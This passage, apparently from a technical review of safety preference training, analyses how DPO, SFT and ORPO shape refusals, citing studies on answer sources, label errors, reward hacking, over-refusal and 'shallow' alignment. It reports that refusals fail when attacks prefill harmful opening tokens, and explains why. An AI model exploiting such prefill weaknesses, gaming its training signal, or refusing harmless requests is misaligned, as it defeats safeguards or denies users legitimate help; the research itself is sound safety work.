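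Likelihood displacement is a different problem from reward hacking. In the experiment that trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", the label matched the trainer's intent and the one-word answers left little room for style, yet "Yes" briefly gained probability. Reward hacking can occur while the chosen answers become more probable, so tracking their log-probability will not reveal it.

### Pairs from one model or from several

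The main evidence on refusals comes from *More is Less*, in which Wang and colleagues varied the source of the answers used in DPO. They first trained six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one epoch of SFT on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then ran three epochs of DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, using the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts each time. They tested the models on 100 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

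| Chosen over rejected | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Larger model's answer over the model's own | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF's chosen answer over the model's own | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
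| Best over worst from six models | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Best over worst from eleven models | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| SafeRLHF's original pair | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Model's own best over its own worst | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Every model was safest when it had written both answers in each training pair. Training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own led to an attack success rate of 0.56, compared with 0.16 for pairs it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF.

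When Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways from UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five general benchmarks stayed within 0.02 whatever the source. They conclude that the problem is specific to safety, but the comparison only weakly supports this. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, which preference training is not meant to change, whereas AdvBench tests the behaviour that the safety pairs were supposed to teach. A model that had learned only GPT-4o's style from general chat data might do just as well on the general benchmarks. Some individual scores also changed much more than the averages. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, Mistral v0.3 scored 0.37 on the knowledge test MMLU, down from 0.47 with the original pairs, but 0.50 on TruthfulQA, up from 0.39.

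### Evidence for a shortcut

Wang and colleagues attribute the high attack success to reward hacking. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, the loss dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps. When the model wrote both answers itself, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high. They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped when the model had written both. Across all the models and datasets, attack success was lowest at moderate separability. They argue that very separable pairs let a model rely on surface cues, while pairs that are hard to separate provide too weak a safety signal.

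Neither finding shows what the model used to tell the answers apart. A linear classifier would also easily separate a clean set of refusals from the harmful answers they are preferred over, because the first word or two often identify a refusal, and the loss on such pairs could fall just as fast. A near-zero loss means that the pairs have saturated, so the models trained on GPT-4o's answers may have stopped learning early instead of learning something harmful. The safety results do not include the SFT models before DPO, so it is unclear whether DPO on mixed pairs made them less safe or just failed to improve them.

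The search for a particular shortcut failed. Wang and colleagues took the pairs that prefer SafeRLHF's chosen answers to the model's own, with an attack success rate of 0.51, and removed one difference at a time:

| Control | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Same average length for chosen and rejected answers | 0.49 |
| Stray formatting, speaker labels and list symbols removed | 0.60 |
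| Only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt, as scored by GPT-4 | 0.53 |

With 100 test prompts, even the rise to 0.60 could be chance. If several features separate the answers, removing one leaves the others, so these controls don't rule out a shortcut made up of many small cues. The length control matched the average lengths, but according to the analysis in *Selective Tie Learning*, length could still enter the margin through its correlation with other features. The experiments establish that attack success depends on the source of the answers, but they don't demonstrate any particular shortcut.

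### Who decided which answer was better

Part of the result has a simpler explanation. In the top three rows of the large table, the outside answer was always labeled as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, regardless of which was safer. The models had already had safety training, so some of their own answers were presumably refusals. When the model refused and the outside answer complied, training on that pair pushed the model toward complying.

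Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the chosen answers were refusals. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, so pairs with one of them as the preferred answer and the model's own as the rejected answer may often have had their labels reversed. Controlling for length, format or relevance would not correct that.

In the bottom four rows, human raters or a reward model compared the answers. Averaged over the six models, attack success is between 0.54 and 0.57 in each of the top three rows and between 0.14 and 0.28 in each of the bottom four. The rows where a reward model labelled the answers are the fairest comparison, since they differ mainly in who wrote the answers. Their averages are 0.28 for six writers, 0.22 for eleven and 0.14 for the model alone. Self-written pairs still have the lowest attack success, but the gap is much smaller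 than the one between 0.56 and 0.16. *More is Less* also describes a version in which a reward model chose between GPT-4o's answer and the model's own. That version would help separate the effect of the writer from that of the label, but the full table of safety results doesn't include it.

### Keyword counts and judged harm

The measured attack success rate also depends on how harm is judged. Besides GPT-4o's scores, Wang and colleagues report a keyword count, which treats an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. Mistral v0.1, trained on the best and worst answers from six models, has an attack success rate of 0.89 by keywords and 0.03 by GPT-4o's judgement. Most of its answers evidently contained no stock refusal but were not harmful enough to score 5.

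Counting refusal keywords also changes which dataset ranks best. By this measure, pairs drawn from eleven models gave a lower success rate than self-written pairs on five of the six models, and the same rate on Llama-3.1-8B. On Mistral v0.3, the rate was 0.12 with the eleven-model pairs and 0.68 with the self-written pairs. The eleven-model pairs seem to have taught more standard refusals, while the self-written pairs seem to have taught the models to avoid harm using different wording.

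The judge isn't fully reliable either. In one printed example, the user asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. A Llama-2 model, trained to prefer SafeRLHF's answers over its own, describes in general terms what such a script should do but provides no code. GPT-4o gave this answer the maximum score of 5. The model doesn't refuse, but its answer is of very little use to an attacker.

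### Different in content, alike in origin

These results seem to conflict with the advice from Razin and colleagues. Their CHES filtering favours pairs with clearly distinct answers, but very separable pairs did worst in *More is Less*. Both findings make sense if the two answers should differ in what they do (large $\Delta_c$) but match in source and style ($\Delta_s$ close to zero). A refusal and a harmful answer sampled from the same model come close to this, whereas an answer from GPT-4o paired with a similar one from a smaller model has a small $\Delta_c$ and a large $\Delta_s$.

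The best support in Wang's data comes from two rows with the same chosen answers. The average attack success rate was 0.26 with SafeRLHF's own rejected answers and 0.57 when the target model's answers replaced them. Models from the Alpaca family wrote both answers in the original pairs, so a borrowed pair can work fairly well if both answers come from similar models. But the original pairs also had human labels, which the replacements lacked.

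*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) supports the claim about content. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive safety pairs worked better than on the larger set they came from. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, training on 1,000 high-quality pairs reduced the success rate of refusal-suppression attacks to 0.240, about the same as the 0.250 from 5,000 unfiltered pairs.

Pairs whose answers come from different sources can still work. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) used a safer model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs improved safety, but text quality suffered unless SFT came first. The safer model was chosen for its safety, so an answer's source probably matched its safety more often than in Wang's pairs.

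A direct test of this interpretation would need a refusal and a harmful answer from each of two writers for every prompt. One training run would pair answers from the same writer, and another would always take the refusal from one writer and the harmful answer from the other. In both runs, every chosen answer would be a refusal and every rejected answer would be harmful, so wrong labels could not explain a difference in attack success between the runs. None of these studies made that comparison.

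### Self-written and borrowed refusals

The video company Bilibili chose refusals written by the model itself for this kind of reason when training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*). For the safety pairs, the developers compared refusals from a human-written collection with refusals that the SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to decline. When the preferred refusal was human-written, the rejected answer came from the SFT model, so the label could be predicted just from who wrote each answer.

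They adopted the self-written refusals because the human-written ones had high perplexity under the SFT model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. According to the report, training towards such improbable text made the model refuse too often and forget other skills, but it gives no figures for the comparison. In its one example, the human-written refusal is a short generic apology, whereas the self-written one explains why computer viruses are harmful and suggests how to protect against them. The benefit could therefore come from the explanation rather than from who wrote the refusal.

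In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) treat stock refusals as outliers, meaning answers that are improbable under the original model and nearly the same for every prompt. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", while the most common five-word opening for ordinary requests accounted for only about 1% of answers. They then used SFT to teach the base model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned each almost perfectly within about 100 steps and repeated it on harmful requests it had not seen, so learning a fixed refusal looks much like learning any fixed string.

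They also measured the size of the gradient that each kind of target produces at the model's output layer. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation and 7.3 for natural answers written for each prompt. So a stock refusal can produce a very large gradient before the model gives it readily, even though its score vector is probably short afterwards.

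Zhang and colleagues compared DPO on the pairs supplied with PKU-SafeRLHF against DPO on pairs selected from 50 of the model's own answers to each prompt. They selected these pairs using two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm, favouring answers that were both safe and informative. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench answers that a judge rated harmful, straight after DPO and after further SFT on ordinary instructions.

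| Model | Dataset pairs, after DPO | Own pairs, after DPO | Dataset pairs, after more SFT | Own pairs, after more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

Self-written pairs have only a small advantage here, and none on Mistral straight after DPO. This is roughly what the reading predicts, because both answers in each dataset pair already came from the same model, Alpaca-7B. But the selection rule also differed, so the remaining gap may have nothing to do with who wrote the answers.

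In another test, Zhang and colleagues took every preferred answer from Alpaca-7B's own safe answers, choosing the least probable, the most probable or a random one. After DPO, 12.9%, 14.8% and 11.9% of answers were harmful, respectively, so choosing the most probable refusal gave no immediate benefit. It did help the training last, since the rates after more SFT were 65.8%, 58.6% and 61.0%. These figures are not comparable with the table, because the selection rule used there gives 13.3% in this test and 58.1% in the table.

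Relying on a model's own answers also excludes some prompts from training. For 34% of the prompts, none of Alpaca-7B's 50 answers was safe enough to use. These are probably the prompts where the model most needed a refusal. Bilibili's method of asking for a refusal through the system prompt may avoid some of this loss.

Preference pairs written by the model itself can fail to teach it to refuse, even when every prompt has a refusal. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tried DPO three times on a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model and its predecessor. Two attempts used other people's pairs, and one used the model's own refusals as the preferred answers over its own harmful ones. None stopped compliance with harmful requests. With the self-written pairs, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

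Displacement cannot explain this failure. The reported reward for the refusals rose by 0.85, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 means their log-probability rose by 8.5. If a refusal had 50 tokens and the rise was spread evenly, each token became only about 19% more probable. That would rarely change the first word of an answer from a model that nearly always complies. Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that the margin measures the probability of two given texts, not the model's choice of first word.

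### An audit of preference labels

If wrong labels explain part of Wang's result, their frequency and their effect on the trained model matter. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built preference labels in recorded steps. A language model noted features of each prompt and answer, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the answer declined, and fixed rules turned these notes into a label. Of the 465 pairs in their training set, only 90 had a refusal labeled as better than harmful compliance, while 373 had a helpful answer labeled as better than an unnecessary refusal.

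In an earlier version, the labelling model read the prompt again with each answer. For 291 of 481 pairs, it described the same prompt differently depending on the answer. Reading each prompt once and reusing the description reversed 65 of 465 labels. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it on both versions, five times each. It refused 40.8% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard set with the new labels and 43.8% with the old ones. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts with either set of labels.

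When asked directly for a verdict, the same labelling model reversed 93 of the 443 labels on which it expressed a preference. Training on these verdicts instead of the rule-based labels raised refusal of the harmless prompts by 5.1 points, again with no detectable change on toxic prompts. Human raters did not check the final labels, so it is unclear which version is more accurate. The audit does show that reversing 14% to 21% of the labels can noticeably change how often a model refuses. The share of wrong labels in Wang's source-labelled pairs is unknown.

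The audit data also contain a possible shortcut, even though one model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote every answer. Its instructions were either to answer directly, to be cautious, or to decline anything near a sensitive topic. The answer written under the instruction to decline was rejected in 346 of the 465 pairs and chosen in 75. That instruction asked for brief refusals, so the answers probably had a recognisable style. A model trained on these pairs could lower its loss on most of them by avoiding that style, without learning to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

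## Why trained refusals can be brittle

Another shortcut is to learn mainly the opening words of a refusal. If those words almost guarantee that the rest of the answer will be safe, training can lower the loss by making the model more likely to start with them, with little change to its later predictions. The resulting refusal is brittle: it appears under ordinary prompting but fails when something in the context gets the answer past its usual opening.

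### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues reported this pattern in 2024 and called it shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models, which had no safety training. For each of 330 harmful requests they took a harmful answer written by another model. At every position in that answer, they measured how far the chat model's prediction of the next token differed from the base model's. Their measure was the KL divergence:

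$$D_t = \sum_z \pi_{\text{chat}}(z \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. If the chat model gives one of them a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.20, the divergence is 1.34. If the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.85, the divergence is 0.011. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

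A small change can be enough to break a trained refusal because the opening of a response largely determines what follows. When Qi and colleagues made base models begin their responses with a refusal phrase, most of the harmful answers disappeared.

| Opening | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
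| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had already learned from ordinary writing that text that starts by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it. Safety training could therefore remove nearly all harmful answers by teaching the model to open with a few words of refusal.

In an extreme case, training could cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leave the probability of everything after that token at 1. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0, yet the model would complete it if the first token were already in place. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful answers to plain requests, but the attack success rate was 42.1% when the answer already contained five harmful tokens. With forty, it rose only to 57.0%.

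Later training can also weaken refusals by changing the first few tokens of the response. After ordinary SFT on conversation summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a loss that mainly restrained changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

Preference training also concentrates on the early tokens of answers that aren't refusals. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) cut short the answers in general preference datasets. A reward model trained on full answers picked the better answer 75.85% of the time on a standard test, compared with 76.35% when trained on the first 40% of each answer and 69.92% when trained on the first quarter. DPO also worked about as well on shortened answers, and a model trained with DPO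 on full answers differed from its reference model mostly at the early tokens. This concentration can have more serious consequences for refusals. If a chat model's later sentences resemble those of its reference model, an ordinary answer may be slightly worse, but a response to a harmful request may contain the instructions that the refusal was supposed to withhold.

### Predictable tokens and small gradients

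SFT and DPO both train on every token of a refusal, so it isn't obvious why they should mostly change its beginning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gives a mathematical explanation. Autoregressive consistency is the tendency of a model to continue an answer in the way it began. The theorem assumes a strong form of it, in which the base model becomes almost certain of every token after some position $t_c$. For any $\epsilon > 0$ there must be a $t_c$ such that

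$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

This must hold for every answer in the safety data, both refusals and harmful answers.

The proof begins at the softmax. If $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities, a small change in the scores changes the probabilities through the matrix $A = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. When one token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, this matrix is small:

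$$\|A\|_F^2 \;\le\; 1 - \|p\|^2 \;\le\; 1-(1-\epsilon)^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

In other words, once the model is nearly certain of a token, changing the scores slightly hardly moves the probabilities. If the gradient of the scores with respect to the parameters has size at most $C$, then the gradient of a late token's log-probability has size at most

$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The SFT gradient is a sum of such terms over the refusal. The DPO gradient is a sum over both answers, multiplied by a common weight that never exceeds $\beta$. In both cases, late positions contribute little if $\epsilon$ is small, so the theorem covers both losses. The last part of the proof extends this from one training step to many. Each step makes the late tokens slightly less certain, but if the total amount of training is small enough, the late predictions stay within a chosen tolerance $\delta$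 of the base model's.

The assumption is much stronger than what the paper measured. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off around 0.5. The paper calls this a soft version of the assumption, since a sentence can usually continue in several equivalent ways. But at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ is 1, so the bound no longer implies any reduction. By the measure $2(1-p)$ from the section on gradients, an opening word with a probability of 0.05 contributes 1.9 and a later token with a probability of 0.5 contributes only 1, but an answer can contain hundreds of these later tokens.

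The limit on the amount of training is also restrictive. A softmax probability can change by at most about 0.35 per unit of change in the scores. If the bound $C$ also applies at the first position, the theorem's conditions imply that no opening word's probability can change by more than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta}-\sqrt{\epsilon}\big)$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the bound is 0.12. This is too small for a model to go from rarely opening with "I" to nearly always doing so, which is the change refusal training produces. The theorem assumes that the model has already learned the opening. It explains why predictable tokens have small gradients, but it doesn't describe a full training run.

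The theorem is also a better guide to SFT than to DPO. The gradient on an already likely token shrinks as SFT raises the token's probability, but it grows as DPO lowers that probability in a rejected answer, so DPO's change can speed up until the margin saturates. Kumar and colleagues measured an average fall in log-probability of 3.3 per token well into the harmful answers, which would take a token's probability from 0.5 to about 0.02. DPO therefore had a large effect on the late part of those answers, contrary to the theorem's conclusion.

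### Position or predictability

An earlier explanation identifies a token's position, rather than its predictability, as the cause. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. On this view, the gradient signal weakens along the answer, so later positions are only partly trained.

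A weakness in the argument is that language models of this kind use the same parameters and the same number of layers at every position, so no parameters are used only for early tokens, and later predictions do not pass through a deeper network.

Bach and colleagues have good evidence that the later positions are under-trained. The divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 later. They also looked for tokens that scored higher under the base model than under the safety-trained model, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Lowering the scores of such tokens during generation cut the success rate from 47.5% to 0.2% for attacks that supply a harmful opening. The small differences that remain late in an answer evidently still carry information about safety, though this result doesn't explain why they are small.

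The two explanations predict the same result for an ordinary refusal, because its least predictable words usually come first. Their predictions differ when the decision whether to refuse comes later in the response. Training should then change the model most around that decision if predictability is the cause, but most at the start of the response if position is the cause.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) comes close to testing this with models that write an assessment of the request before they decide whether to refuse. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that stated the decision and then faded. This favours the predictability explanation. But the decision also came later in the models' training data, so the result is better evidence of where the change occurs than of the gradients that produced it.

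### One weight for every token

Neither explanation depends on comparing two answers, and both apply to SFT. A pairwise loss may add something further. The DPO margin is a sum over tokens:

$$M = \sum_t m_t^+ - \sum_t m_t^-$$

Here $m_t^+$ and $m_t^-$ are the changes in log-probability, relative to the reference model, of the $t$-th tokens in the chosen and rejected answers. All the tokens share the factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$, which shrinks as the margin $M$ grows.

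Suppose the refusal opens with "I" and the harmful answer with "Sure". Training raises the probability of "I" from 0.05 to 0.95, which adds 2.9 to the margin, and lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.003, which adds 5.1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, this total increase of 8 reduces the factor that scales the gradient from 0.5 to 0.018, even though the probabilities of later tokens haven't changed.

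The table compares the upward push on the score of "I" with the push on a later refusal token whose probability is still 0.5. The push is $1-p$ for SFT and $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)(1-p)$ for DPO.

| Token | SFT, before | SFT, after | DPO, before | DPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.0005 |
| Later refusal token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.0045 |

Under SFT, each token keeps its own error signal, so the model continues to learn the later token at full strength. Under DPO, the gradient on that token falls to 1/28 of its starting value even though the model has learned nothing about it. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the DPO weighting factor would still be 0.31, compared with 0.5 at the start.

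This argument is an inference from the loss and still needs to be tested by experiment. It also assumes that the model learns the opening words first. The shared factor slows all further change once the margin is large, whichever tokens produced it, so hundreds of small changes late in the answers could also make the margin large enough to slow learning before the model has learned to open with a refusal.

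Evidence from general chat data suggests that this second case is a real possibility. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO spread its reward almost evenly over the tokens on one pair from UltraFeedback. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that the many later tokens dilute the few important early ones. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that giving early tokens more weight improves on standard DPO. The tokens that carry most of the reward can also change during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the top fifth at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. The overlap should have been larger if the opening words had accounted for most of the margin early and stopped further learning on the rest.

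Kumar and colleagues ran the closest test for refusals. They compared training schemes with and without reference resets, which undo saturation. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over their three models, when the answer already has a harmful opening.

| Order of the pairs | Reference resets | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random (standard DPO) | no | 45.3% |
| Fixed, easy to hard | no | 40.8% |
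| Growing pool, harder pairs added gradually | no | 33.2% |
| Three stages, random within each | yes | 34.9% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | yes | 22.6% |

Adding resets to the growing pool lowered the rate by 10.6 points, so saturation probably contributes to brittleness. But the growing pool alone did slightly better than resets with random order, so a trainer can get much of the benefit without resets.

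The results also give little evidence that saturation harms later tokens in particular. The full staged scheme lowered harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 by an average of 9.0 each, 2.7 times as much as standard DPO. Over the whole answer, the reduction was about three times as large as with standard DPO. If the opening words had been reducing the gradient on later ones, the scheme should have helped later positions more than average, but it strengthened training by a similar proportion throughout the answer.

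A more direct test would change only whether the tokens share a factor. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, developed a suitable loss for general preference training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log\sigma\big(\beta(m_t^+ - m_t^-)\big)\Big]$$

This loss gives each position its own factor, which in the example would fall to 0.018 at the first position and stay at 0.5 wherever nothing had changed. An experimenter could train one model with this loss and another with DPO on the same safety pairs, then compare how much each had changed at every position. If DPO's shared factor makes refusals shallow, the DPO model should have changed less at the later positions, and the gap should narrow as $\beta$ falls.

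### Refusal circuits after three kinds of training

Refusals can also depend on too few parts of the network. A refusal circuit is the set of internal components that produce a refusal, including attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared these circuits after ordinary SFT, SFT on answers with safety reasoning before the decision, and ORPO. ORPO adds a pairwise term to the SFT loss, which still gives every refusal token its own error signal if the pairwise term saturates.

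Three base models were trained for three epochs with each method, then tested with adversarial requests from WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT. The tests also measured how often the models refused XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
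| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO withstood the attacks better than ordinary SFT in every model. The pairwise term may not explain the whole difference, because the training data also differed. Both SFT methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. ORPO needed pairs, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it by matching the safety prompts to the original BeaverTails data.

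The search for the circuits used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Each test replaced a component's activity on the harmful prompt with its activity on the harmless one and measured how far the model's preference moved from refusing towards complying. A positive effect means the component supports refusal, and an effect of 1 means replacing its activity shifts the preference all the way to that of the harmless prompt.

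In Llama, one attention head in layer 30 worked against refusal under all three methods, with effects of -0.33 after SFT, -0.20 after SFT with reasoning and -0.15 after ORPO. After SFT with reasoning, one MLP layer had the largest effect, at +0.90, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLP layers. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect evenly, with every tested component between +0.24 and +0.47. SFT with reasoning produced uneven effects in Gemma, ranging from -0.44 to +0.25 in the MLP layers and close to zero in the attention heads. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effects under all three methods.

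In all three models, the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts after SFT and after ORPO were also closer to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. Adding reasoning to the answers seems to have changed how the models compute a refusal more than adding a pairwise term did. The rankings of Gemma's components after SFT and ORPO are less reliable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.45 after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning.

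A refusal can depend on its first few words even when the circuit producing it is spread over many components. The study compared parts of the network, not positions in the answer, so it can't show whether ORPO's refusals depended less on their first few words.

### How much the pairwise loss adds

Most of the brittleness probably comes from token-by-token training on refusals that always start at the beginning of the answer. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with SFT and reinforcement learning, without applying a pairwise loss directly to it, and its refusals were still shallow. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* gave the same model more SFT on plain refusals, but attacks that supplied a harmful start to the answer still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time. The test counted any continuation without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

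Qi and colleagues kept the supervised loss but added training examples in which the refusal begins partway through a harmful answer. This cut the attack success rate after forty harmful tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. People rarely write such examples, and a model that already refuses rarely produces the harmful openings they require. Without these examples, even large gradients on the later words of a refusal would only teach the model to finish a refusal it had already begun.

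The pairwise loss may make this worse when $\beta$ is high or training runs for many epochs, the conditions under which Zhao and colleagues found DPO weaker than SFT against harmful openings. In Kumar and colleagues' two closest comparisons, at a $\beta$ of 0.1, resetting the reference model lowered rates of 33% to 41% by 6 to 11 percentage points. Some of that reduction may not come from undoing saturation, because resets also let the model move further from its starting point. The pairwise loss therefore seems to be a smaller, adjustable contributor, though its effect through how the margin is divided among tokens has not been measured.

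## How refusal training reaches harmless requests

Training on harmful prompts alone can cause over-refusal, the opposite failure to brittleness. The same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so a training step that makes a model refuse one request also changes how it answers others.

### One step, measured on another prompt

Take a harmful prompt $x$, with a refusal as the chosen answer and harmful compliance as the rejected one, and a harmless prompt $x'$, which the model could either refuse or answer helpfully. Let $s_R$ be the score vector of the refusal to a prompt and $s_C$ that of the compliant answer, and let $\delta$ be their difference:

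$$\delta(x) = s_R(x) - s_C(x)$$

A DPO step on the harmful pair changes the parameters by $\eta w\,\delta(x)$, where $w$ is the usual weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$. The refusal margin on the harmless prompt is the log-probability of refusing minus that of the helpful answer, and its gradient is $\delta(x')$. To first order, the step therefore changes that margin by

$$\eta w\;\delta(x') \cdot \delta(x)$$

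If the inner product is positive, learning to refuse the harmful prompt makes a refusal of the harmless one more likely relative to the helpful answer. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* linearises the DPO margin in the same way and uses inner products to estimate how training on one dataset affects another.

The product has one part from raising the refusal and one from lowering the harmful answer:

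$$\delta(x')\cdot\delta(x) = \big[s_R(x') - s_C(x')\big]\cdot s_R(x) \;+\; \big[s_C(x') - s_R(x')\big]\cdot s_C(x)$$

SFT on the refusal has only the part with $s_R(x)$, with a weight of 1.

A one-word case shows how much the other part can matter. Suppose only the model's last layer is trainable, and on each prompt the model either opens with "I" and refuses or opens with "The" and complies. If $h$ and $h'$ are its hidden states for the two prompts, the inner product is exactly $2\,h \cdot h'$. Razin and colleagues found that such dot products were positive for every pair of prompts they checked. In this simplified setting, learning to refuse one prompt would therefore push all the others towards refusal. The table splits the product into its parts, in units of $h \cdot h'$, before and after the model learns to refuse the harmful prompt.

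| Probabilities on the harmful prompt | From raising "I" | From lowering "The" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" 0.20, "The" 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| "I" 0.95, "The" 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 2 |

Under SFT, the push on the harmless prompt falls by 95% between the two rows. Under DPO the total stays at 2 and only the weight $w$ shrinks, by 23% if $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 83% if it is 0.5. Because of the rejected answer, DPO can keep pushing harmless prompts towards refusal after the model has learned to refuse the harmful one.

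### Why stock refusals add up

One training step on one pair has little effect, but a safety dataset may contain thousands of pairs with nearly the same refusal. *MCP Safety Training* uses one fixed message as the chosen answer for every harmful prompt. The difference vectors of such pairs share a component, which accumulates over many steps while the rest largely cancels.

Suppose each pair's $\delta$ is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and an individual vector of length 3, and that all these vectors are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two pairs' $\delta$ is then only 0.1. But when 1,000 pairs are added up, the shared part has length 1,000, while the individual parts together have length of about 95. The shared direction makes up 99% of the sum's squared length, compared with 10% of each pair's. All 1,000 pairs therefore push any harmless prompt whose own $\delta$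 points partly along that direction.

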